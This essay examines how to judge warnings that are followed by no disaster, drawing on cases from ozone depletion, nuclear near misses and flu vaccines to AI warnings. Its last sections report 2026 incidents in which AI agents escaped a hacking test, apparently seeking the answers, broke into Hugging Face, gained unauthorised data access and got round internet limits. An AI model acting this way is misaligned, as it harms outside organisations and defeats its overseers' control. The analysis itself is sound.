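In one case, the Inquiry avoids outcome bias by using a counterfactual to criticise decisions that turned out fairly well. It says that the four governments took a risk in the second half of 2021, and that the results would have been disastrous if the vaccines had been less effective or if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants.

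### Why the ozone model deserves more trust

The ozone model rests on measurements that don't depend on its conclusion. Chemists measured the reaction rates in laboratories, and instruments on aircraft detected chlorine where the ozone was disappearing. Flaxman and colleagues had independent estimates of how deadly the virus was, but they had to infer the effect of each measure from the same falling death counts they were trying to explain. Fear, official advice and compulsory orders all came within a few weeks of each other, and each could have produced a similar fall in deaths.

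Human behaviour affects both models, but in different ways. In the ozone model, it mainly affects the quantity of chemicals that factories make. Researchers can try several quantities without changing the chemistry, because the rate at which chlorine destroys ozone doesn't depend on what people do. An epidemic spreads through human contact, so a wrong guess about what people would have done changes R, and with it nearly every later infection in the model.

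The case for lockdowns is easier to dispute than the case for the ozone treaty. A sceptic about the treaty can reject the figure for 2065, but still has to explain why chlorine at the levels the world was approaching in the 1980s would not have destroyed ozone. A sceptic about lockdowns can accept everything that Flaxman and colleagues assumed about the virus, replace only their assumption about behaviour, and get a far smaller number of lives saved.

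## Telling an averted disaster from a false alarm

People who warn of a disaster can claim they were right if it happens and credit their precautions if it doesn't. Someone selling tiger repellent in New York could use the same reasoning, citing the absence of tigers as proof that the product works. Critics object that a claim that fits every outcome is no evidence about the danger, and that the preparedness paradox makes such claims sound respectable.

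The objection is right about that way of reasoning. In the earlier example, where the precaution was 90% likely to work, a quiet outcome lowered belief in a threat from 50% to 47%. A disaster, which had a 5% chance of happening, would have raised it to 100%. Weighted by how likely each was, the two results average to the original 50%, as they must for anyone whose beliefs are consistent. If a disaster would make someone more confident that the threat was real, a quiet outcome must make them less confident, so they can't count both as confirmation.

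Sceptics can make the same mistake by saying that a quiet outcome shows the threat was exaggerated and that a disaster shows the precautions were useless. Fourcultures' *That was the Y2K that wasn’t* notes that people have cited the Year 2000 problem both for and against the precautionary principle, the idea that officials should act against a possible serious harm before they have proof of it.

A fall from 50% to 47% is too small to settle many arguments. A firmer answer requires another observation, one that would differ between an averted disaster and a false alarm. If the repellent is keeping tigers out of New York, there should be tigers just outside the area it covers, but nobody has reported any in New Jersey. A warning becomes testable when the person giving it says beforehand what they would expect to find if they were wrong.

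### Mechanisms and repaired faults

One test is to set out how the harm would happen and check each step separately, as chemists did with chlorine and ozone. But a mechanism can be real and still not endanger the people officials want to protect. In the 1970s, scientists found that saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, and in 1977 the United States required a warning label. Most scientists now think saccharin doesn't have this effect in humans, according to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter in a European Environment Agency report.

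Records of faults that people found and fixed are also useful, as in the Year 2000 case, but not every fault would have caused a disaster. Suppose engineers repair 200 faults in a city's water system. To learn how many of them mattered, they could pick 20 at random and reproduce them in a test system. If one of the 20 cuts off the water, the best estimate is that about 10 of the 200 would have done so, though with such a small sample the true number could be as high as 50. The test could also count against the engineers, whereas the seller of tiger repellent offers no such test. If none of the 20 does any harm, the sceptic has good evidence that most of the repairs were unnecessary.

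### Counting near misses at nuclear plants

Accidents that damage a nuclear reactor's core are so rare that counting them reveals little about whether safety rules work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore also studies near misses, through the Accident Sequence Precursor programme it set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of the core melted.

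The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Plants must report certain faults and unplanned shutdowns. Analysts take what went wrong as given, then use a computer model of the plant to calculate the chance that its remaining defences would also have failed, leading to core damage. If equipment was out of order but nothing else happened, they calculate how much this added to the risk of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

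As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid while one of its two emergency generators is under repair. The core will be damaged if the other generator fails (a 2% chance) and the staff then can't restore power in time (a 5% chance). The risk is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, so the event is a significant precursor even if the other generator starts normally. With both generators available, and assuming they fail independently, the risk would have been 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00002.

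The NRC lists every significant precursor since 1969. Adding up each event's probability of core damage gives a rough idea of how many would have damaged a core with average luck.

| Period | Significant precursors | Sum of their probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–1979 | 41 | 1.00 |
| 1980–1989 | 12 | 0.04 |
| 1990–1999 | 3 | 0.01 |
| 2000–2023 | 1 | 0.01 |

The list leaves out Three Mile Island because the core there was damaged. It was the only such accident at an American commercial plant in these 55 years, and it happened in the first 11. That timing could be luck, since a single accident would fall in those years one time in five even if the yearly risk never changed. The near misses are much stronger evidence that the plants became safer, especially since more reactors were running in the later decades.

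Two events account for 0.7 of the total for 1969–1979: a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, which an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks, and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco. Without them, the total still falls from 0.30 in the first 11 years to 0.06 in the next 44. The NRC cautions that the simpler calculations it used until 1992 may have overstated some risks. It also thinks it undercounted precursors in the 1970s and 1980s, because it usually ignored failures that left a backup working. It advises against judging safety from these figures alone.

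The analysts found that parts of the feared meltdown sequence were occurring. In September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open, an event the NRC later rated at one in 1,000. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. If the fear of meltdowns had been baseless, pumps, valves and generators would hardly ever have failed, or no combination of failures would have threatened the core.

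Precursor counts can still mislead because they don't show how much risk each event carried. For the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), analysts reviewed 165 event reports from 2024 and identified ten precursors. They counted 74 over ten years, the fewest in any decade of the programme, but two of the 74 accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

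The NRC also found no statistically significant increase over the decade and took this as a sign that its oversight remains effective. That conclusion is too strong, because the risk could stay level whether or not oversight works, and with so few events the NRC could miss a real increase. Emergency generator failures caused 16 precursors in the latest three years, equal to the highest number in the programme's history.

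### Forecasts with and without action

A self-defeating forecast, one that prompts people to prevent what it predicts, is hard to score because it turns out false even if the danger was real. An official who expects a flood can avoid this problem by giving two probabilities of flooding, one if the town takes preventive measures and one if it does not.

Suppose one forecaster says the chance of a flood is 80% with the old wall and 5% with the new one, while another says 10% and 5%. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The town builds the new wall and stays dry, so both score 0.05² = 0.0025. They disagreed only about the old wall, and nobody can score those forecasts.

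The two forecasters could have predicted the height of the sea, which a wall barely affects. Suppose the first had put the chance of the water rising above the old one-metre wall at 80%, and the second had put it at 10%. The water reached two metres, so the first scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the second scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. If the water had stayed below one metre, the first would have scored 0.64 and the second 0.01, and the first could not have explained the wrong forecast by crediting the new wall.

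One storm isn't enough to judge either of them, since an event with a 10% chance happens about one time in ten. Forecasters also can't always find a quantity that the precaution doesn't affect. During an epidemic, precautions change how far the virus spreads, but forecasters can still predict how often it kills the people it infects, or what will happen in places that take no precautions.

### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

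In January 1976, twelve soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one died. They had a new strain of influenza that resembled the virus of 1918–19, which killed 40 to 50 million people worldwide. Sencer and Millar (2006) report in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that blood tests suggested the new strain had infected more than 200 soldiers. Sencer was the director of the CDC in 1976.

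President Gerald Ford, who said he preferred to "gamble on the side of caution", asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. As Hansen and Tickner recount, about 40 million of 200 million Americans had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme that December, and the epidemic never came.

The vaccine almost certainly didn't prevent an epidemic. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, including in countries with no vaccination programme. Vaccinating a fifth of the population would probably not have been enough anyway. If each infected person would have infected 1.5 others without vaccination, a perfect vaccine at that coverage would have reduced the number only to 1.2, and the virus would have kept spreading.

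That leaves a false alarm or a lucky escape. English researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four fell ill, all mildly. A study of monkeys also suggested a mild disease. But six people are too few to show that the virus was rarely fatal. Even if it had killed one in 40 of those it infected, all six would have survived 86% of the time. The lack of outbreaks elsewhere is better evidence that the virus was too weak to cause a pandemic. On balance, 1976 looks like a false alarm, but officials couldn't have known that when they decided in March to vaccinate.

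### A wrong forecast or a bad decision?

The officials' forecast was wrong, but their decision could still have been reasonable. The influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 killed about 70,000 and 33,000 Americans and cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If the vaccine would have halved the cost of a pandemic like 1968's, spending $135 million was worthwhile as long as the chance of such a pandemic was above about 7%.

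Some of the officials' reasons for expecting a pandemic were poor. One theory, based on the country's epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968, was that major epidemics came every 11 years. Three dates give only two intervals, which could easily match by chance. Another theory was that dangerous strains returned after 60 or 70 years. But experts also believed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, which was a better reason to worry. Hansen and Tickner conclude that mass vaccination was not obviously the wrong choice, even with hindsight.

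This is fair if the only alternative was to do nothing, but one member of the committee that advised the government on vaccines suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. He thought officials should be careful about putting foreign material into 200 million people. The minutes record no real discussion of the idea. By some accounts, Sencer and a few others rejected it during a break because the vaccine would take too long to distribute. Their concern was serious, because in 1957 the epidemic had come early and people had received only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks.

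Storing the vaccine would have avoided a harm that nobody foresaw. By mid-December, the CDC had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis, including six deaths. The disease affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. At those rates, 40 million people would have 200 to 400 cases if vaccinated and fewer than 40 if not. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation.

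Sencer said that officials reconsidered the programme three times and suspended it the third time. They did so because the vaccine seemed to be hurting people, not because they had decided the threat was over, and they planned to resume the programme if swine flu returned.

Officials could have decided in advance what would make them start or stop vaccinating. For example, they could have made the vaccine immediately but begun injections only after an outbreak somewhere other than Fort Dix, with a review at the end of the southern hemisphere's winter. Many people could have died under such a plan if the virus had spread faster than the vaccine could reach them. Officials needed to compare that risk with the risk of unknown side effects, but they seem to have dismissed the option without doing so. The decision to make the vaccine is therefore easier to defend than the decision to start using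 it when they did.

### The pandemic of 2009

In April 2009, health officials identified another new influenza virus in Mexico and the United States, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic in June. Many governments ordered large amounts of vaccine, but most people who caught the virus had only a mild illness. A year later, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, accused the WHO and European health authorities of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. It also criticised the secrecy around the experts who had advised the WHO, some of whom might have had links to drug companies.

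The WHO was right that the virus would spread around the world, but the death toll did not approach that of 1918, as people had feared it would. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but most people who die of influenza are never tested. Researchers led by Fatimah Dawood later estimated that about 284,000 people died in the first year (range roughly 150,000 to 575,000). That is similar to the 250,000 to 500,000 deaths that Hansen and Tickner give for influenza in an ordinary year, although the victims in 2009 were much younger.

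The 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic is a poor example of the preparedness paradox because the virus was less deadly than many people had feared. The vaccine doesn't explain why the toll wasn't higher. In the United States, for example, most of the vaccine arrived after the autumn wave had peaked.

The WHO's own review committee, which reported in 2011, was chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written a study of the 1976 programme for the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (1978). The committee found no evidence of wrongdoing, but it criticised the WHO for keeping its advisers' names secret and for lacking a consistent measure of severity. The official pandemic phases described how widely a virus had spread, not how many people it was likely to kill. Many people probably heard "pandemic" as a forecast of mass death, while the WHO could say it had forecast only spread. Separate forecasts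 of spread and deaths would have made the warning easier to understand beforehand and to judge afterwards.

The Council of Europe's complaint about secrecy was stronger than its complaint about money, because governments had to order vaccine months before they knew how dangerous the virus was. They could still limit the waste later. In January 2010, France cancelled 50 million of the 94 million doses it had ordered, after it became clear that one dose per person was enough and that few people wanted the vaccine.

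### How common are false alarms?

Critics of the precautionary principle say it leads governments to regulate many harmless things. To test this, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They accepted only four of these as false alarms. Hansen and Tickner's 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency reports the same result.

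They accepted a case only if it met two conditions:

1. Regulators suspected a risk and took mandatory action to reduce it.
2. Later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk.

To judge the evidence, they relied first on reviews by international bodies, then on national reviews, and only then on individual studies. Sorting their full list of cases by verdict gives these totals:

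| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | Claims that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

One of the 28 real risks is the destruction of the ozone layer, which a 1994 book had dismissed as a false alarm. The other three false alarms were the 1976 swine flu programme, limits on using radiation to kill germs in food, and the US Department of Agriculture's 1971 plan for extra maize planting, made because it expected southern corn leaf blight to return. The blight did return but did much less damage than the year before, probably because the weather had changed, so this case sounds more like luck than a false alarm.

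The count of four false alarms depends heavily on the criteria. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, there would be 36 false alarms, or 41% of the list. A standard that requires strong evidence of safety is very hard to meet. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans.

The MMR scare was also false in the ordinary sense, but Hansen and Tickner exclude it because no regulator restricted the vaccine. This makes sense in a study of excessive regulation, but their total therefore doesn't measure how often alarms in general are false.

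In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Cox (2007) argues that the researchers made it too easy for a risk to count as real. For example, he says they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and assumptions about children swallowing contaminated soil as evidence that the feared risks of dioxin were real. He thinks such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the researchers found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that others might sort some cases differently, but stand by the overall result.

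A bigger problem is that most of the 88 cases came from just four works by critics of regulation, who presumably chose examples that would interest readers. The cases weren't a random sample of regulations, so four out of 88 isn't the rate at which regulators raise false alarms. Suppose a country makes 1,000 rules, of which 300 are unnecessary, and critics write about the 88 most controversial. If only four of those 88 are unnecessary, a review of the critics' list will miss the other 296 false alarms. The true rate could also be lower than four in 88, because the critics were looking for false alarms.

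Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with dangers that regulators ignored, which is more than this evidence supports. The cases of ignored dangers that the European Environment Agency had collected for an earlier report weren't a random sample either. The agency had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions and received none that it considered suitable. The lack of suitable examples and the weakness of most of the critics' published ones are embarrassing for them, but neither shows how common unnecessary precautions are.

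Hansen and Tickner also suggest that regulators can recognize a false alarm quickly. This was true of swine flu, which had clearly not returned by the end of one winter. Regulators were slower with food irradiation. The United States withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968 after studies found harm in animals, and didn't allow irradiation of spices until 1983.

Researchers could get a better estimate by judging every precautionary rule a government made in one year by the same standard. They would also need to estimate what would have happened without each rule.

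## How AI warnings are judged when disaster does not follow

Researchers and companies have warned about dangerous AI for years, and sceptics now cite those warnings as false alarms. Some of the warnings led to precautions that may have prevented harm, while others were ignored, so the absence of disaster isn't equally strong evidence against all of them.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model (a program that learns to write by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text). OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misuses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and fake social media posts. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and released one less than a tenth as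 large.

The announcement was more tentative than its reputation suggests. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected that some other researchers could copy the model and hoped the delay would give people time to discuss the risks. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, which argued for releasing the model, describes a flurry of media coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release".

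Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academics who worked on language had reacted mostly negatively to OpenAI withholding the full GPT-2 model. Some said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get attention. On its website, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI researchers can't go on for long without considering how people might misuse what they release.

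OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could train the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI had not seen anyone do this outside a study. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version half its size. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

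OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and its detection results show why. Its best detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. If the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and GPT-2 wrote one in every 1,000 posts on a website, then out of 100,000 posts the detector would flag 95 by GPT-2 and 4,995 by people. About 98% of the flagged posts would be human writing. A company with tools like these could easily miss a modest spam campaign, though it would probably notice enough fake news to change an election.

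The delay can't explain much of the quiet during those nine months. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that by August OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, although some of them also chose a staged release. A precaution that others can get around so easily is unlikely to work, so a quiet outcome is fairly strong evidence that the danger was small. The months after November are stronger evidence, because anyone could then download the full model, and it did not become known for any major disinformation campaign.

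The warning looks like a false alarm about GPT-2, but it has proved much more accurate about language models in general, since people now use far more capable ones to produce spam and fake posts in bulk. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* had said that the problems would grow with larger models. Whether the decision to delay the release was sensible is a separate question. It kept other researchers from using one model for some months, which was a fairly small sacrifice for a precaution against an unfamiliar risk.

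Critics still cite GPT-2 when they dispute new warnings. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model very good at finding ways to break into software, and an article on RubicOnline reminded readers that OpenAI had once called GPT-2 too dangerous. A commenter in AbuAssar's forum thread *GPT-2* (2026) thought OpenAI's caution had been fair in 2019, when nobody knew what good text generators would do, but called the claims about Mythos a marketing gimmick. The commenter at least judged OpenAI by what it knew at the time. But GPT-2's harmlessness is very weak evidence about Mythos, because writing plausible paragraphs and breaking into computers are different abilities.

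In *Language model safety and misuse*, OpenAI says it believes its approach to releasing models reduced harm "compared to a more hands-off approach". That may be true, but OpenAI did not try the hands-off approach, so the claim needs the same kind of evidence as a town's claim that its wall prevented a flood.

### What the pause letter predicted and what it asked for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it. The letter called for laboratories to use the pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts would check, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop.

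The letter made very few predictions. It said AI with human-competitive intelligence could pose profound risks, and asked whether society should risk losing control of its civilisation. It didn't say GPT-4 was about to cause a catastrophe, or that one would follow within six months if nobody paused.

No major laboratory announced the pause that the letter requested, so the letter's supporters can't say that the pause prevented a disaster, and this is not a case of the preparedness paradox. The quiet months that followed are evidence against predictions of a catastrophe in 2023, but much weaker evidence against the letter's main argument that companies should agree on safety rules before building something dangerous. A person can support that argument while thinking that the next model will probably be harmless, just as a town can require fire exits in a building that is unlikely to burn this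 year.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a better reason to reject the letter calling for a pause than the lack of a disaster. In *AI safety*, he accepted that a pause was urgent if one shared the assumptions of people who fear that AI will turn against humanity. He did not yet share them, because an AI that could decide to doom humanity still seemed very different from the systems that had recently astonished people. His objection is about how AI would cause a disaster, which people can investigate without waiting to see whether one happens.

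### Does a run of failed warnings prove anything?

The blogger Scott Alexander uses the term "generalized anti-caution argument" for the habit of dismissing a warning because earlier ones came to nothing. In an example read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), a patient wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug. His doctor says it may not be safe, but he takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and at 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

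Alexander applies this to the computing power used to train AI. People who worried about models trained with 10²³ arithmetic operations, then 10²⁴, then 10²⁵, can look foolish by the third warning, even though they never claimed to know how much computing power would make a model dangerous.

We can work out how much the doctor should learn from the safe doses. Suppose she is 90% sure that the drug has a fatal dose below 1,000 mg and thinks it is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range. The patient survives 500 mg.

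| Doctor's estimate | Before any dose | After 500 mg is safe |
|---|---|---|
| The drug has a fatal dose below 1,000 mg | 90% | 82% |
| The fatal dose lies between 500 and 750 mg | 22.5% | 41% |

The patient is right that his survival should make the doctor less confident that the drug is dangerous. But the next increase is nearly twice as likely to kill him as she first thought, because half of the doses that might have been fatal have proved safe. If a doctor had started out only 10% sure that a fatal dose existed, her confidence would fall to about 5%, and her estimate of the risk from the next increase would stay near 2.5%. The argument is therefore much stronger for people who already had good reasons to expect danger, and those reasons must come from elsewhere.

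Readers of Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten raised this problem. One asked how many safe doses the doctor should see before she admits that the drug is harmless. Another calculated that if someone is 99% sure an event will happen on one of the next 1,000 days, and 990 days pass without it, the probability that it will happen at all should drop to about 50%. A reply said that nobody would need to wonder whether the Cuban leader Fidel Castro was immortal if he were alive at 90, but they would if he were alive at 150. Nobody has a table for AI like the ones doctors have for human lifespans, and one commenter pointed out that it isn't clear whether to measure the approach to danger in years, computing power or training data.

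The confidence of the earlier warnings also matters. If a researcher gives each of five models a 20% chance of causing serious harm, and her estimates are correct, all five will prove harmless about a third of the time. If she gives each a 90% chance, that should happen only once in 100,000 times, so sceptics can fairly count five harmless models against her. A warning that a model "might not be safe" is closer to the 20% forecast, though nobody can check this when the people giving warnings never attach numbers to them.

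### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among the strongest sceptics, and their case does not depend on counting failed warnings. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that ordinary institutions can keep it under control. They accept that AI will cause serious harm, and they worry about inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power. They are much less worried about an AI causing a catastrophe by pursuing a goal its makers did not intend.

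Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, a speculative risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero, and that research could help to establish whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements resolved the matter. Until research resolves the question for misalignment, Narayanan and Kapoor say, estimates of its probability are personal judgements that vary by orders of magnitude, because there are no similar past events to count.

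They argue that disaster is unlikely because of how organisations adopt machines. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run anything important. If an AI learned to hide its bad behaviour during tests, engineers would have to get better at detecting that, and they could use AI to help.

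On this view, a quiet outcome would be partly due to routine precautions, such as testing, regulation and hospitals' reluctance to buy software they don't understand. This is different from calling the danger imaginary. A lack of disasters would therefore not show that a ban on powerful models had been necessary, because less drastic measures might have been enough. The essay recommends measures that would help whichever side is right, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report accidents.

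*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that some of the essay's own predictions, about forecasting and persuasion, have already failed or soon will. This is a fair way to argue with sceptics because they also make forecasts, and those who ask for a record of failed warnings should accept one that includes failed reassurances.

### The Year 2000 comparison

People who work on AI safety sometimes compare themselves to the programmers who fixed date bugs in computers before 2000 and then heard that the problem had been a hoax. The comparison is a useful warning about hindsight but weak evidence about AI. The programmers knew exactly what the fault was and could test for it by setting a computer's clock forward. They also had a deadline, and by the end of 2000 everyone knew which systems had failed.

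Most AI warnings have no deadline, so there is no date by which they can be judged false. This makes it possible to declare a false alarm too early or to keep waiting indefinitely for the disaster. Sceptics can also cite Quiggin's account of the Year 2000 problem, in which worried managers bought far more protection than they needed. It is reasonable to suspect that some spending on AI safety is similarly excessive, but confirming this would take evidence about particular projects.

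The opposite mistake is to credit precautions before anything has tested them. Some people said that Anthropic's limited release of Mythos had been handled well. Informed Citizen's *The drill* advised readers not to "mistake the absence of a disaster for the presence of a defence", objecting that no public body had handled anything because no crisis had arisen.

### What changed in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) got out of a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' ability to attack computer systems, and the agents seem to have been looking for the answers to the test. Fowler (2026) reports in *Fragments* that Anthropic then checked its own records and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' data.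 He compares the incidents to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Warnings about AI have now been followed by actual incidents, but none of these incidents was a catastrophe. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that although the agents acted without any human's approval, they did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's computers.

In these incidents, as with the stuck valves at American nuclear plants, part of a feared sequence occurred and the rest did not. AI systems pursued a goal in a way their makers had not intended, got past a barrier and harmed an outside organisation, and OpenAI took several days to notice. The systems did not permanently escape their maker's control, and nobody died. The incidents are strong evidence against the claim that AI systems would never do such things, but weaker evidence about whether the later steps could follow.

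Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists several facts that make the incident less alarming. The test was about hacking, which suggested the idea of hacking to the agents, and OpenAI had switched off some of the model's usual restrictions. The test environment may also have been badly built. Scott Alexander still considers the incident a textbook case of what people had warned about, because the agents were told to solve a problem and did so in a way nobody wanted. He complains that some people call an event speculative until it happens.

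The incident only partly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They expect most of the harm from AI to come from its use in the wider world, but these agents did harm while their developer was still testing them. The outcome was still roughly what they would predict, because the misbehavior fell far short of disaster and the company stopped to fix it.

People who doubted the danger mostly found reasons to keep doubting it. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, collected the responses he received online. Some people called the attack a marketing stunt, while others said that software has no intentions or that the model was only imitating stories about hackers. The marketing theory fits the facts badly, since Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. The other two objections may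 be right about what goes on inside the model, but they don't change the harm to a company whose data has been stolen. Every's *Agents Find a Way* (2026), which was more careful in its scepticism, described such attacks as "leaks, not heists" and blamed a very persistent model running without its usual restrictions. That explanation makes the agents less sinister, but the leak still reached another company.

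Critics have now made the charge of marketing both after a warning that came to little and after an attack that happened. Someone who would make it in either case isn't learning anything from the outcome. Sceptics find the same fault in people who claim every quiet year as a success.

### What a pause could show in hindsight

Several companies slowed down after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic paused some of its training, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August. In September it paused work on its most capable models again, after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. Reuters then reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably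 stay within what it was allowed to do.

If no AI disaster occurs in the next year, people will argue about whether these decisions prevented one. The absence of a disaster will be weak evidence either way. Two weeks without an accident, for example, would be likely at almost any company, with or without a pause. The September incident is more informative because it shows that whatever OpenAI fixed during the August pause was not enough to keep every agent within its limits.

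Shelving a model is even harder to judge, since nobody will see what the public would have done with it. It probably cost OpenAI a good deal of money, which suggests that the company took the test results seriously, but a company can be sincere and mistaken. Three kinds of later evidence could help:

- OpenAI could publish how often the model overstepped its limits in tests, and what it did when it overstepped them.
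- A competitor might release a similar model without fixing the problem, much as other groups copied GPT-2.
- OpenAI might release a repaired version, and outsiders could compare its behaviour with that of the original.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, a coordinated pace of progress across the industry, and cooperation between countries. If the industry slows down and no disaster follows, critics will be able to call the slowdown a waste. They will have a stronger case if no disaster follows even without a slowdown, but only against people who said what they expected and by when. The evaluators could record dangerous behaviour that a company caught before release, and without such records neither side will have much evidence.

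### Could preventing small failures make things worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, raise the possibility that successful safety work could be harmful as well as look unnecessary. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The kind thing is to refuse, because the chalk won't prevent the fall but will let her climb higher first.

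Their argument about AI has the same structure:

1. A serious safety failure will happen sooner or later.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. We shouldn't do things that we expect to make matters worse.

The argument's conclusion is that we shouldn't make AI safer. The three philosophers present it as a puzzle because the argument seems sound but hardly anyone will accept the conclusion, and they ask which premise is wrong. They don't think the argument applies to sterilising surgical instruments or checking aeroplanes, because those precautions don't obviously make the instruments or aeroplanes more dangerous over time.

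An example with invented numbers shows when safety work can increase the total damage by delaying failure. Suppose AI's power doubles every year, and a failure would do damage of 1 in the first year, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and 8 in the fourth. Without safety work, AI fails in the first year, and people are so shocked that they stop building it. The total damage is 1. With safety work, the first failure comes in the fourth year and does damage of 8. If the safety work might instead prevent failure altogether, the chance of that would have to be more than seven in eight to reduce the expected damage.

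Suppose nobody stops after a failure. Without safety work, AI fails every year, and the damage totals 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15. With safety work, it fails only in the fourth year, and the damage is 8. The second premise is false in this version, because a small first failure doesn't prevent the later ones.

Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar objection, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city, and we can save only the village. If we save it, the first successful attack will be the larger one on the town, yet we should obviously save it. They agree that we should, but answer that AI may be different because the destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself, which they admit makes the calculation delicate.

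They also answer people who hope that safety will improve faster than danger. Safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, and near-perfect safety needs great precision, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. If safety and danger grow together, a brief lapse will eventually come when it can do great harm. These are good reasons to doubt that safety will be perfect, but they don't show that a first failure must come, which the argument has to assume.

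Some measures don't fit the comparison with chalk. Cappelen and colleagues concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because they make climbing safer and give the climber something to grab as she falls. Limits on what an AI agent can reach might similarly make a failure both less likely and less harmful.

The most practical answer comes from their definition of a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Withholding safety measures to learn from such an event would be a terrible choice if people could learn from smaller ones. None of the 2026 incidents came close to that death toll, but they exposed weaknesses at both companies. Investigating near misses and making them public can provide some of the warning that a disaster would, without letting one happen.

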